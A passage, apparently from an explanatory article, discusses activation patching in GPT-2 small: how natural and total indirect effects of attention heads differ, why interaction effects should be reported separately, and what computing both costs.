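- Using very similar prompts makes the interaction small, but can hide the same heads. When the two names are merely swapped, none of the four induction heads makes the top 26 by TIE, though head 5-5 comes second when the names are unrelated.
- Measuring every possible group would account for all interactions, but takes far too long in a large model.

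They therefore recommend reporting the interaction as a separate result, as Ikram and VanderWeele did for medicine. A large value indicates that a head's effect depends on the prompt, and the pattern of signs may suggest which groups of heads are worth testing together.

The warning is easier to defend than the interpretation of the signs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could match signs to roles because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do, partly by knocking out whole groups of them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that the values would be hard to interpret in a model whose functions are spread over many components. Even in this well-studied circuit, three of the eight backup heads don't show the expected negative interaction.

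Reporting both effects takes little extra computation. After the two ordinary runs, each component needs one patched run for the NIE and another for the TIE. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that makes 290 runs per pair of prompts, instead of the 146 needed for one effect. Readers could then see that head 9-9 scores 2.575 in one direction and 0.294 in the other, even if the difference is still unexplained.
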